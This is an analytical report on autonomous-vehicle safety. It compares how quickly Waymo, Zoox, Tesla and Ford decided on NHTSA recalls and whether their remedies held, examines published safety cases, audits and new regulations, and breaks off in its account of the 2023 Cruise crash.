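Federal law requires a manufacturer to tell NHTSA about a safety defect even if the defect has never hurt anyone. Once a company decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to file a report under Part 573 of the federal regulations. The report's chronology matters most here because it dates the events that led to the decision, which outsiders otherwise rarely see.

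A company has to report a defect even if it doesn't have a repair yet. Waymo decided on 8 June 2026 to recall cars that had driven into freeway construction zones, and it filed the recall four days later while it was still developing a remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo also reported a defect involving flooded roads before it had a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report.

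The deadline is weak because the five days run from the company's own decision, so a company can delay the deadline by putting off that decision. American courts have held that the duty also applies when a manufacturer should have recognised a defect, but the government then has to prove that the manufacturer should have recognised it.

A software update counts as a recall because the law requires a remedy, and changing faulty software is a repair, whether a mechanic installs the update or the car downloads it. Waymo and Zoox own all the driverless cars they recall, so they have no customers to notify, and they sometimes finish the repair before they decide on the recall. Such a recall has little effect on the cars, but it requires the company to describe the fault publicly and then send NHTSA progress reports.

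### Why raw counts mislead

Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, about twice the previous record for one carmaker in one year, which GM set in 2014 when it recalled its faulty ignition switches. Both totals came soon after NHTSA had penalised the carmaker for responding slowly to defects. GM agreed to pay $35 million in May 2014, and Ford signed a consent order in November 2024 with a penalty of up to $165 million. NHTSA had concluded that Ford took too long to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras and gave the agency incomplete information. The order required Ford to review three years of recalls and file new ones if it had left vehicles out.

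A company under such an order has good reason to recall any car it suspects may be defective. So some of Ford's recall total is probably due to the order rather than to worse cars, though nobody outside Ford can say how much.

Ford also makes many more kinds of product than a taxi operator. *Ford Motor Company Recalls Reported in 2026* lists 36 recalls in roughly the first four and a half months of that year, covering about 9.8 million vehicles. The defects include block heaters that could catch fire in 55 vehicles, loose seat bolts in 179,698, and hard tops that could crack and come off. A driverless taxi company has few chances to make such mistakes, especially if it buys its cars from a carmaker.

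Careful companies may also have more recalls because they find more of their defects. Suppose one company finds 9 of the 10 safety defects in its products, while a rival finds 6 of 15. The first company has more recalls, but its products have only one undiscovered defect, compared with nine in the rival's.

A larger fleet encounters unusual hazards more often, so Waymo could have found more defects as it grew even if each car had become safer. A Waymo recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, and its recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488.

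### How long companies take to decide

One way to measure how quickly a company acts is to count the days from the first event that it names in its filing to its decision to hold a recall:

$$D = t_{\text{decision}} - t_{\text{first event}}$$

Waymo's flooded-road recall is the simplest case. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted driving the same day in places and weather where this could happen again, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April, so $D$ is 4 days.

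Waymo decided on its construction-zone recall 58 days after the first incident listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. A company committee started meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put some operational fixes in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo's Safety Board took up the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on the recall on 8 June.

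The result depends on what counts as the same defect. The Phoenix cars missed closure signs, while the Bay Area cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. If the Bay Area incidents count as a separate defect, $D$ falls from 58 days to 21. Waymo treated all the incidents as one defect, which made it look slower. A company more concerned with appearances could have started the chronology in May.

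Zoox has filed recalls at very different speeds. Its fastest decision followed a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, when a robotaxi wrongly predicted that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into its lane. Zoox paused all its driverless cars that day. It found that the error occurred only above 40 mph, resumed service on slower roads two days later, and updated every car by 17 April. It decided on the recall on 23 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), so $D$ is 15 days. In 2026, Zoox took 17 days to decide on a recall after one of its cars drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that it had found no other such event.

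Zoox took much longer to deal with cars that crossed lane lines near intersections. One car stopped in front of an oncoming lane on 26 August 2025. Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November, had found 62 unnecessary crossings by 5 December, and decided on a recall on 16 December, 112 days after the first event. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) mentions no restriction on driving in the meantime. No collision resulted, but Zoox's response was less cautious than Waymo's response to its construction-zone problem.

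Zoox's slowest recall followed a dispute with NHTSA over whether its cars had a defect. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test cars that had braked unnecessarily hard. Zoox took interim measures the day after each crash, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. Zoox updated its test cars in July and its robotaxis in November, but still maintained that neither braking problem was a defect, because such situations were rare and unlikely to cause serious harm. It filed the recall in March 2025, 316 days after the first crash, "in light of NHTSA's position", and NHTSA then closed its investigation (NHTSA's *PE24015 Close Resume*).

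Tesla decided to recall Autopilot on 5 December 2023, 844 days after NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 August 2021. It did so "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and filed on 12 December, the last day allowed. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) omits the dates of the eleven incidents that prompted the investigation, but it mentions nine warranty claims that might be related. Counting from the earliest claim, on 13 July 2021, would add 31 days. The NTSB had identified much the same problem in the Williston crash of May 2016. Counting from that crash, Tesla took about seven and a half years.

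The table lists the recalls from fastest to slowest. It includes Waymo's school-bus recall and its closed-lane recall of November 2026, whose exact decision date is unclear.

| Recall | First event | Decision | Days | First protective step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 20 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 4 | Restrictions the same day |
| Zoox, wrong prediction | 8 Apr 2025 | 23 Apr 2025 | 15 | Driverless cars paused the same day |
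| Zoox, heavy smoke | 20 Jun 2026 | 7 Jul 2026 | 17 | Interim measures after the decision |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 1 Oct 2026 | By 19 Nov 2026 | At most 49 | Update on 6 Nov |
| Waymo, construction zones | 11 Apr 2026 | 8 Jun 2026 | 58 | Restrictions after meetings that began on 20 Apr |
| Waymo, school buses | 22 Sep 2025 | 2 Dec 2025 | 71 | Software fix from 5 Nov |
| Zoox, lane crossing | 26 Aug 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 112 | Partial fix on 7 Nov |
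| Zoox, hard braking | 24 Apr 2024 | 6 Mar 2025 | 316 | Interim measures the next day |
| Tesla, Autopilot | 13 Aug 2021 (investigation opens) | 5 Dec 2023 | 844 | None before the recall |

Tesla's chronology has too little detail to make its 844 days comparable with the other figures. Its count starts with an action by the regulator rather than with a car's behaviour on the road, as the others do. The true figure is longer, but how much longer depends on which early crash first revealed the defect. For Waymo's closed-lane recall, the filing date of 19 November sets an upper limit on $D$. If Waymo also met the five-day deadline, it decided no earlier than 12 November, so $D$ is between 42 and 49 days.

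Even with a full chronology, $D$ can make a careless company look good. A company that overlooks a fault for a year and then reacts quickly to the first case it notices will have a small $D$, because $D$ doesn't measure how hard a company looks for faults. It also favours fleet operators, which can recall their own cars without contacting owners or dealers.

A long $D$ does not always mean that the public remained at risk. Zoox took interim measures within a day of its first hard-braking crash and updated the whole fleet 119 days before it agreed to the recall. After the update, the dispute was mostly about whether to call the old behaviour a defect. The lane-crossing case had a shorter delay but probably exposed the public to more risk, because the first fix arrived after 73 days and was only partial.

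### Whether the remedy held

A quick recall is of limited use if the fault comes back. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June 2026, with new software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down if the car might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), citing Waymo's filing, reports that three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones three days after the update.

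That last date is uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an* (2026) dates an incident with three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November. If this was the same incident and that date is correct, it happened before the update and isn't evidence that the update failed. Waymo's filing probably has the right date, since a company has little reason to invent one that makes its repair look worse.

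California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also pointed to a Waymo that had tried to pass highway patrol cars while they were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The regulator acted first in November, whereas in May Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after seven of its cars entered a work zone.

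Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of the month, so Waymo kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

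The June remedy seems to have worked for about three months, until something changed. Waymo's June filing lists incursions on three days within a 38-day period. At that rate, there should have been about eight such days between 25 June and 1 October, but the reports of the November filing mention none. Waymo may instead have driven less on freeways as it resumed service, or left out incidents it considered unrelated. If the remedy did work at first, a later software release could have weakened it, or the cars could have met a kind of closure that the engineers had not tested. The newer sixth-generation system might also have contributed, because the June recall covered only the fifth generation and the November one covered both.

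This explanation would reflect better on the June repair than on the company's later checks. By the time Waymo returned to freeways, it knew that closed lanes were a weak point and should have been routinely testing each new release against a wide range of closures. The fault came back anyway, and the first attempt to contain it in November lasted less than a week. NHTSA is also examining whether Waymo's school-bus remedy worked.

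Tesla's remedy made Autopilot's warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the system outside suitable highways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, four and a half months after the filing, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one into whether the remedy was enough (NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024)). The agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the remedy. It also objected that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

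By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A carmaker that relies on dealer visits would struggle to match that rate. But the figure doesn't show whether the new warnings had any effect on drivers.

Carmakers' repairs can also fail because they are done incorrectly. Ford recalled 91,198 F-150 pickups in 2026 because of faulty repairs made under a 2020 recall, according to CarPro's *Weekly Recalls* (2026). The trucks' daytime running lights could stay too bright. The fault is minor and unrelated to driver assistance, but it took about six years to put right.

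Zoox's slowest recall in the table provides the best evidence of a lasting remedy. By February 2025, Zoox reported that neither braking problem had recurred since 28 April 2024. This evidence is weak because the fleet was small and the situations were rare, but the company that argued longest over whether it had a defect may have repaired it well. The speed and quality of a repair therefore need to be judged separately.

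### Candour or poor release control?

Waymo's admirers can read its frequent recalls as candour, since it recalled its whole driverless fleet after one empty car drove into floodwater and published the number of cars that had entered each construction zone. Its critics can reply that a company with good control over its software releases would have had fewer faults to disclose.

Companies' own descriptions don't help much. Waymo accurately emphasised in June 2026 that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" (Quartz (2026)). But Tesla also called its Autopilot recall voluntary while rejecting NHTSA's analysis, and Zoox did so after disputing the hard-braking defect for months. Nearly all American recalls are voluntary in the sense that the manufacturer files before the government orders it to.

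Asking how each defect got onto the road is more useful. Some faults show up only in rare situations, such as a smoky fire scene that hasn't been cordoned off. Finding and reporting such a fault quickly is a good sign, because no company can test everything in advance. A fault introduced by a new release is more worrying. Waymo's cars started driving past stopped school buses after an update changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, so the company had made a working system worse. A known fault that returns after a recall is worse still, because the company has already had a warning.

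On this basis, the flood recall and Zoox's smoke recall mostly support the charitable reading, while the school-bus and closed-lane recalls point to weak release control. Both readings of Waymo are partly right. It reports its faults quickly and in useful detail, but it has twice put cars back on freeways before it had properly fixed the closed-lane problem.

Supporters of established carmakers also predicted that carmakers' remedies would remove hazards, while software-first companies would only add warnings. Waymo does not fit that prediction, because it kept its cars off flooded roads and freeways while it worked on repairs. Tesla fits if it counts as a software company, because its update still let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

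### What the delays imply about origin

The table has no recall by an undisputed incumbent, so it cannot test the prediction that carmakers decide faster. A carmaker may be absent from a list like this because its Level 2 system has no defects, or because it blames drivers for whatever goes wrong. Ford, for instance, designed its cruise control to ignore some stationary vehicles at high speed, and might not regard that as a defect.

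The evidence on how quickly established carmakers recall defects comes from ordinary parts rather than automated driving systems, and it shows delays. GM took about a decade to recall its ignition switch, and NHTSA penalised Ford for delay in recalling its cameras. But regulators pursue the worst cases, so these are weak evidence of how quickly a typical carmaker acts.

Among the undisputed software-first companies, $D$ ranges from 4 to 316 days. Zoox's own values range from 15 to 316 days, even though its parent company and regulator stayed the same. A software origin alone therefore gives little indication of whether a company would take two weeks or ten months.

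Whether the company accepted that it had a defect is a much better guide to how long the recall took. The two slowest of the nine recalls, Zoox's braking recall and Tesla's Autopilot recall, are also the only two in which the company openly disagreed with NHTSA. If disagreement were unrelated to delay, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. But disagreement itself causes some of the delay, since arguing takes time, and nine recalls from three companies are far from a random sample.

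If Tesla counts as an incumbent, a carmaker had the slowest recall in the table. If it counts as software-first, the range for software companies grows to 844 days, and their origin is an even poorer predictor of how quickly they will act.

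## What published safety cases show

A safety case explains why a company thinks its vehicles are safe enough to drive on the road. It should therefore come earlier than a recall filing, which describes a fault that has already reached the road. None of the companies compared here has published a complete safety case, but several have published parts, from which outsiders can learn how a company reasons and who has the power to stop a launch.

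### From a claim to a test result

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "our trucks are acceptably safe on this road". The developer divides it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough for a test result or an inspection record to support it. The context for each claim includes the route, the weather and the software version. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

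The top-level claim in Aurora's safety case (2023) is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it. Three are that the vehicle drives safely when everything works, stays safe when something breaks, and copes with misuse and unavoidable events. The other two are that the company corrects the safety problems it finds and that it is trustworthy. Aurora has published only the top four levels of the safety case, which it says contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence.

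One of its published test results makes it possible to follow a branch to the bottom:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The trucks are acceptably safe to drive themselves between Dallas and Houston |
| Narrower claim | They are acceptably safe when nothing on the truck has failed |
| Narrowest claim | They avoid the kinds of fatal crash that human truck drivers have caused on this route |
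| Evidence | In simulation, Aurora's system prevented all 29 such crashes from 2018 to 2022 |

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* uses crash data to recreate fatal collisions involving heavy trucks on the route. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. This result plausibly supports the narrowest claim about the system's safety on the route, although Aurora does not word it that way. The inference assumes that past fatal crashes are a fair guide to the route's dangers.

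Safety engineers call a doubt that would undermine a claim a "defeater". The small number of crashes raises one. If the system would fail in a share $p$ of such crashes, its chance of passing all 29 is

$$(1-p)^{29}$$

The probability of a perfect score falls to 5 per cent only when $p$ reaches about 0.098, so a system that fails nearly one such crash in ten could still get a perfect score. Aurora could reduce this uncertainty by simulating more crashes.

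More simulation of the same kind would not help with the assumption about past crashes. Human drivers caused every crash on the list, so it cannot include mistakes that only software makes. A computer does not drink or fall asleep, so it should do well in simulations of these crashes, but it may still drive into a coned-off lane that most people would avoid, as Waymo's cars did.

A reviewer should also ask whether Aurora trained its system on the situations it then tested. Aurora uses NHTSA's catalogue of crash types for both training and testing, and Koopman and Wagner warn against training a system on the data meant to validate it. Aurora could use the same catalogue without reusing the test scenarios, but it ought to explain in its safety case how it kept the training and test scenarios separate.

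### UL 4600

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, the main standard for safety cases of this kind, first published in April 2020. The third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it does not apply to the Level 2 systems that carmakers mostly sell.

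UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case has to address, and an assessor checks how well the case deals with them. It sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says designers should add whatever else their vehicle and route require. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard also leaves companies to work out how to build the argument.

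Companies that follow UL 4600 have to keep checking their safety case after launch. They attach measurements called safety performance indicators to its claims. Aurora gives hard braking as an example. One hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate of hard stops suggests that something has changed and prompts an investigation.

Koopman and Wagner think such feedback is essential because no developer can encounter every rare situation before launch. Suppose there are 50 dangerous situations, each of which occurs on average once every 100 million miles. A company that has collected 100 million miles of data has a 37 per cent chance ($e^{-1}$) of having missed any particular one, so it will probably have missed about 18. After launch, its fleet will encounter one of those 18 every 5 or 6 million miles. At the rate Waymo drove in the first half of 2026, that would happen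 about every ten days.

### Who has published what

A full safety case contains claims, argument and evidence, while a framework leaves out the evidence. In the voluntary self-assessments that NHTSA invites, companies describe how they handle twelve areas of safety, but they need not argue that the vehicle is safe as a result. Loba and colleagues complain that companies' safety reports often leave the argument implicit. Marketing reports contain only favourable statistics.

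| Company | Class | Main published documents | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | Software-first | Safety case framework (2019) | Claims without evidence |
| Aurora | Software-first | Safety case framework; *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) | Claims without evidence; self-assessment |
| Waymo | Software-first | Safety case method (2023); release criteria (2025) | Method without targets |
| Zoox | Software-first | Safety report (2021) | Company safety report |
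| GM | Incumbent | *Self-Driving Safety Report* (2018) | Self-assessment |
| Ford | Incumbent | *A Matter of Trust* (2018) | Self-assessment |
| Mercedes-Benz | Incumbent | Reports on a driverless project with Bosch and on its Level 3 system | Self-assessments |
| Tesla | Disputed | Regular crash statistics | Closest to marketing |

Uber published its safety case framework 16 months after the Tempe crash. Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars* quotes an Uber manager saying the company had to "earn back the trust". Uber had already released a safety report in November 2018. Koopman praised its detail in *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018). He estimated that about 90 per cent of companies had published no report.

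Aurora inherited much of this work when it bought ATG, and its five top claims have the same headings as Uber's. Its chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, had joined Uber from NHTSA after the crash. A fatal accident and a former regulator, as well as software people's habits, therefore helped shape the most open of the safety case frameworks.

Waymo's main document, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), explains how the company builds its safety case but doesn't include the case itself. Favarò and colleagues call it "a methods paper, not a results paper". Waymo publishes results elsewhere, including the crash data that outsiders have checked. Zoox's 2021 report, cited in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), mostly presents the safety features of its purpose-built taxi.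 Tesla compares the miles between crashes in its own cars with a national average, but this shows little without adjusting for differences in roads and drivers.

Carmakers have been more willing to publish together. In July 2019, the same month as Uber's framework, eleven companies released *Safety First for Automated Driving*. They were the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon, and the technology companies Baidu, Intel and HERE. The paper sets out twelve principles and describes how to design and test Level 3 and Level 4 systems to meet them. Koopman and Wagner list it with UL 4600 and ISO 21448 as guidance for developers. It is a serious engineering document, but it describes a method the companies agreed on, so readers cannot use it to judge whether BMW, for example, is more careful than Volkswagen.

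### Why software-first companies publish more

Three of the four undisputed software-first entrants (Uber, Aurora and Waymo) have published the structure or method of a safety case, and none of the three incumbents seems to have done so. If origin made no difference to which three of these seven companies published, the chance that all three would be software-first is 4 in 35, or 11 per cent. Aurora took over Uber's work, so it is fairer to count the two as one company, which raises the chance to 3 in 15, or 20 per cent.

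The pattern is probably real, but the companies' products explain much of it. A company that wants to run driverless cars has to persuade officials and the public that this is acceptable, while the seller of a Level 2 car can say that the driver is responsible. NHTSA's invitation to publish self-assessments covers Level 3 and above, so it didn't apply to Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot. Incumbents that did publish were working on higher levels of automation. GM's 2018 report was about a driverless car it was developing with Cruise. Motional, a driverless-taxi company that Hyundai controls, describes the evidence it weighs before each driverless milestone in its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026).

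No law required Uber to publish its safety case framework. Martin (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, credited Uber with publishing "without a regulator making them" and described what other developers had sent NHTSA as "marketing material". But Uber badly needed public acceptance, because one of its test cars had killed someone and it wanted to continue testing.

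Carmakers may also write safety cases and keep them private. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) notes that ISO 26262 recommends a safety case, so any carmaker that follows the standard should have one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) infers from German research projects that the country's car industry largely agrees on the value of such cases. A carmaker has a good reason not to publish its safety case, because a plaintiff's lawyer could search it for a hazard the company knew about and accepted.

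Software-first companies are not especially open about their safety cases either. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) found that developers in general were reluctant to share them, with Aurora as an exception. Publication is therefore weak evidence of a difference in safety culture, because it shows which companies needed to convince the public but not how carefully the others work in private.

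### Comparing the documents

The best-matched pair of companies would be Aurora and MAN Truck & Bus, a long-established German manufacturer, because both have worked on driverless trucks that run between freight terminals. Loba and colleagues, including a MAN engineer, wrote a paper that draws on a safety argument from a German research project on such trucks. They propose separate arguments about the vehicle, the development process, the law, industry standards and the context, plus one on "soundness", which gives reasons to trust the rest of the case. Aurora's five top claims contain no equivalent to the soundness argument, although both structures cover the company's own organisation. The incumbent's argument is therefore at least as demanding in design as Aurora's. But the paper only proposes a structure, so it cannot show how MAN would decide on a real launch.

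Waymo and Aurora have published enough to compare their decisions:

| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk | The vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads |
| Evidence shown | Test methods and release criteria; crash data and research papers published separately | Selected results, such as the 29 simulated crashes |
| Outside audit | TÜV SÜD, on how Waymo manages the case | Edge Case, on the structure and a sample of claims |
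| What would stop a release | The Safety Board's judgement on twelve criteria | An incomplete safety case, or the Safety Review Board's refusal |

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how three levels of staff at Waymo consider each release. The person responsible for each test method reports its results. A committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a bad result. It can approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog or capping miles in a particular city.

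Waymo's twelve criteria include cybersecurity, predicted crash rates, blocked traffic and obedience to traffic law. One criterion compares its software, in simulated conflicts that another road user starts, with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average drivers used in Waymo's public crash figures. The test leaves out conflicts that Waymo's own vehicle starts, whereas Aurora's 29 crashes include only collisions that its own truck would have caused. Each company would also need the other's kind of evidence, and Waymo has further criteria for this.

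Waymo does not list its targets in the paper, and missing one would not necessarily stop a release. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that a failure to meet stated targets would delay approval. Two years later, they wrote that no criterion outranks the others and that one failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk. They added that single events had blocked whole deployments, but did not describe any. A decision this complicated requires some judgement, but relying on judgement also gives managers under pressure room to approve a release they should have held back.

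The faulty update that led to the school-bus recall presumably went through this process, which has one criterion for obeying traffic law and another for detecting declines in predicted crash performance. Either Waymo's tests did not include enough school buses, which would be a gap in testing, or they did and the results met a target that was too lenient, which would be a poor decision about risk. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the published criteria do not include the targets.

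Aurora has a clearer formal barrier, because it requires a complete safety case before any driverless operation. But Aurora can still complete the case if the truck fails a requirement, by fixing the problem, reducing the risk or having the Safety Review Board accept it. Aurora also describes "business and legal risk considerations" as part of its release process. Any company has to consider these, but an outsider cannot tell how much they influence the board's decision whether to accept a failed requirement.

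Aurora completed its safety case and began regular driverless deliveries in 2025. Within weeks, PACCAR, the established manufacturer of the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that its safety case showed the person was unnecessary. This is a rare instance of an established manufacturer and a software-first company judging the same vehicle, and the manufacturer was more cautious. PACCAR may simply have had more to lose from a lawsuit and less to gain from a launch than Aurora did.

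### What the auditors checked

Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to examine how it manages its safety case (Waymo, 2025). The auditors read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to check whether they followed them. They concluded that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and satisfied an international standard for assurance cases. The audit supports the claim that Waymo has a disciplined process, but it does not establish that the cars are safe.

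In 2026, Edge Case examined the content of Aurora's case more closely. It spent three months reviewing the whole structure and checked the evidence for a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the case well structured and actively maintained. Its announcement does not give the size of the sample, and a sample can miss many poorly supported claims. For example, if 20 of 400 claims had poor evidence, an auditor who picked 30 at random would miss all 20 about one time in five.

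Aurora paid for the audit, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case disclosed this and said that he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Koopman and Wagner were also at Edge Case when they wrote their 2020 paper, so the auditor has close links to its client and to the people behind UL 4600. Such links are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists, but they make the audit less persuasive than one by an assessor chosen by a regulator.

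### Where the law requires a safety case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Manufacturers must now prepare a structured safety case for their hardware, software and operations, Automotive Fleet reports. Permit applications must include a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which the department may show to outside experts (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Some provisions took effect at once and others were due to follow over several months, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

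A company must also drive at least 100,000 test miles before it can offer a driverless car service, or a million for heavy trucks. If it later makes any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days, it needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage and safety-case requirements (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

The mileage for cars is far too small to establish safety. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, average human drivers would have more than a two-thirds chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash. The department will therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case.

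Since 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 has required manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles to document why their systems are safe. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management system. UN Regulation 157 sets similar requirements for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. Both rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Mercedes-Benz obtained approval under the UN rule in December 2021, so it must have given an authority a detailed account of its system's safety. This supports the idea that incumbents make their safety case in private.

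The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but has yet to bring the full system into force. In 2025, the government said it aimed to do so in the second half of 2027. The Law Commissions, whose proposals the Act largely follows, recommended that a company seeking authorisation submit a safety case. The detailed regulations will specify what the safety case must contain.

In 2021, Waymo proposed that companies certify their own detailed safety cases as a first step towards US federal regulation. This would require more than NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, but each company would still judge its own argument.

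### Paperwork, or something to attack

Critics say people often write safety cases to justify decisions they have already made. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its ageing Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined work on the safety case. BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

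*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes that engineers sometimes draw GSN diagrams afterwards to document earlier decisions. The timing raises the same suspicion about Waymo, which opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and was still developing its formal safety case in 2023. Favarò and colleagues reply that the case documents methods Waymo was already using to approve releases. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the formal case could not have stopped the original launch.

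Waymo has taken sensible precautions against wishful thinking. Its template has a column for the limits of each argument and another for the alternatives that staff rejected and why. The people who write the case do not run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo.

Defenders of safety cases argue that a written case gives critics something specific to criticize. Haddon-Cave could count the open hazards because BAE Systems had listed them. Six days after Uber released its framework, Thomas objected in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* (2019) that it did not address how safe is safe enough or what evidence would prove it. Thomas asked Uber to work through one hard goal, such as cybersecurity, in full.

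That kind of criticism is possible only because Uber published its goals. Critics can notice missing claims by reading a framework, but they would also need to see the evidence to discover that a claim is false, which would make their criticism more useful. California's outside experts may be able to identify false claims if the department lets them examine the evidence as well as the company's description of it.

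## Whether ownership, product or regulation explains the differences better

Cruise is the best available test of whether an established carmaker passes its safety habits on to a software company it owns. In October 2023, seven years after GM bought control, one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and the company failed to tell several regulators about the dragging.

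### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path, and drove off.

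Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times count from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

| Seconds | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Woman enters the crosswalk; the Cruise car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
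| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | The car starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

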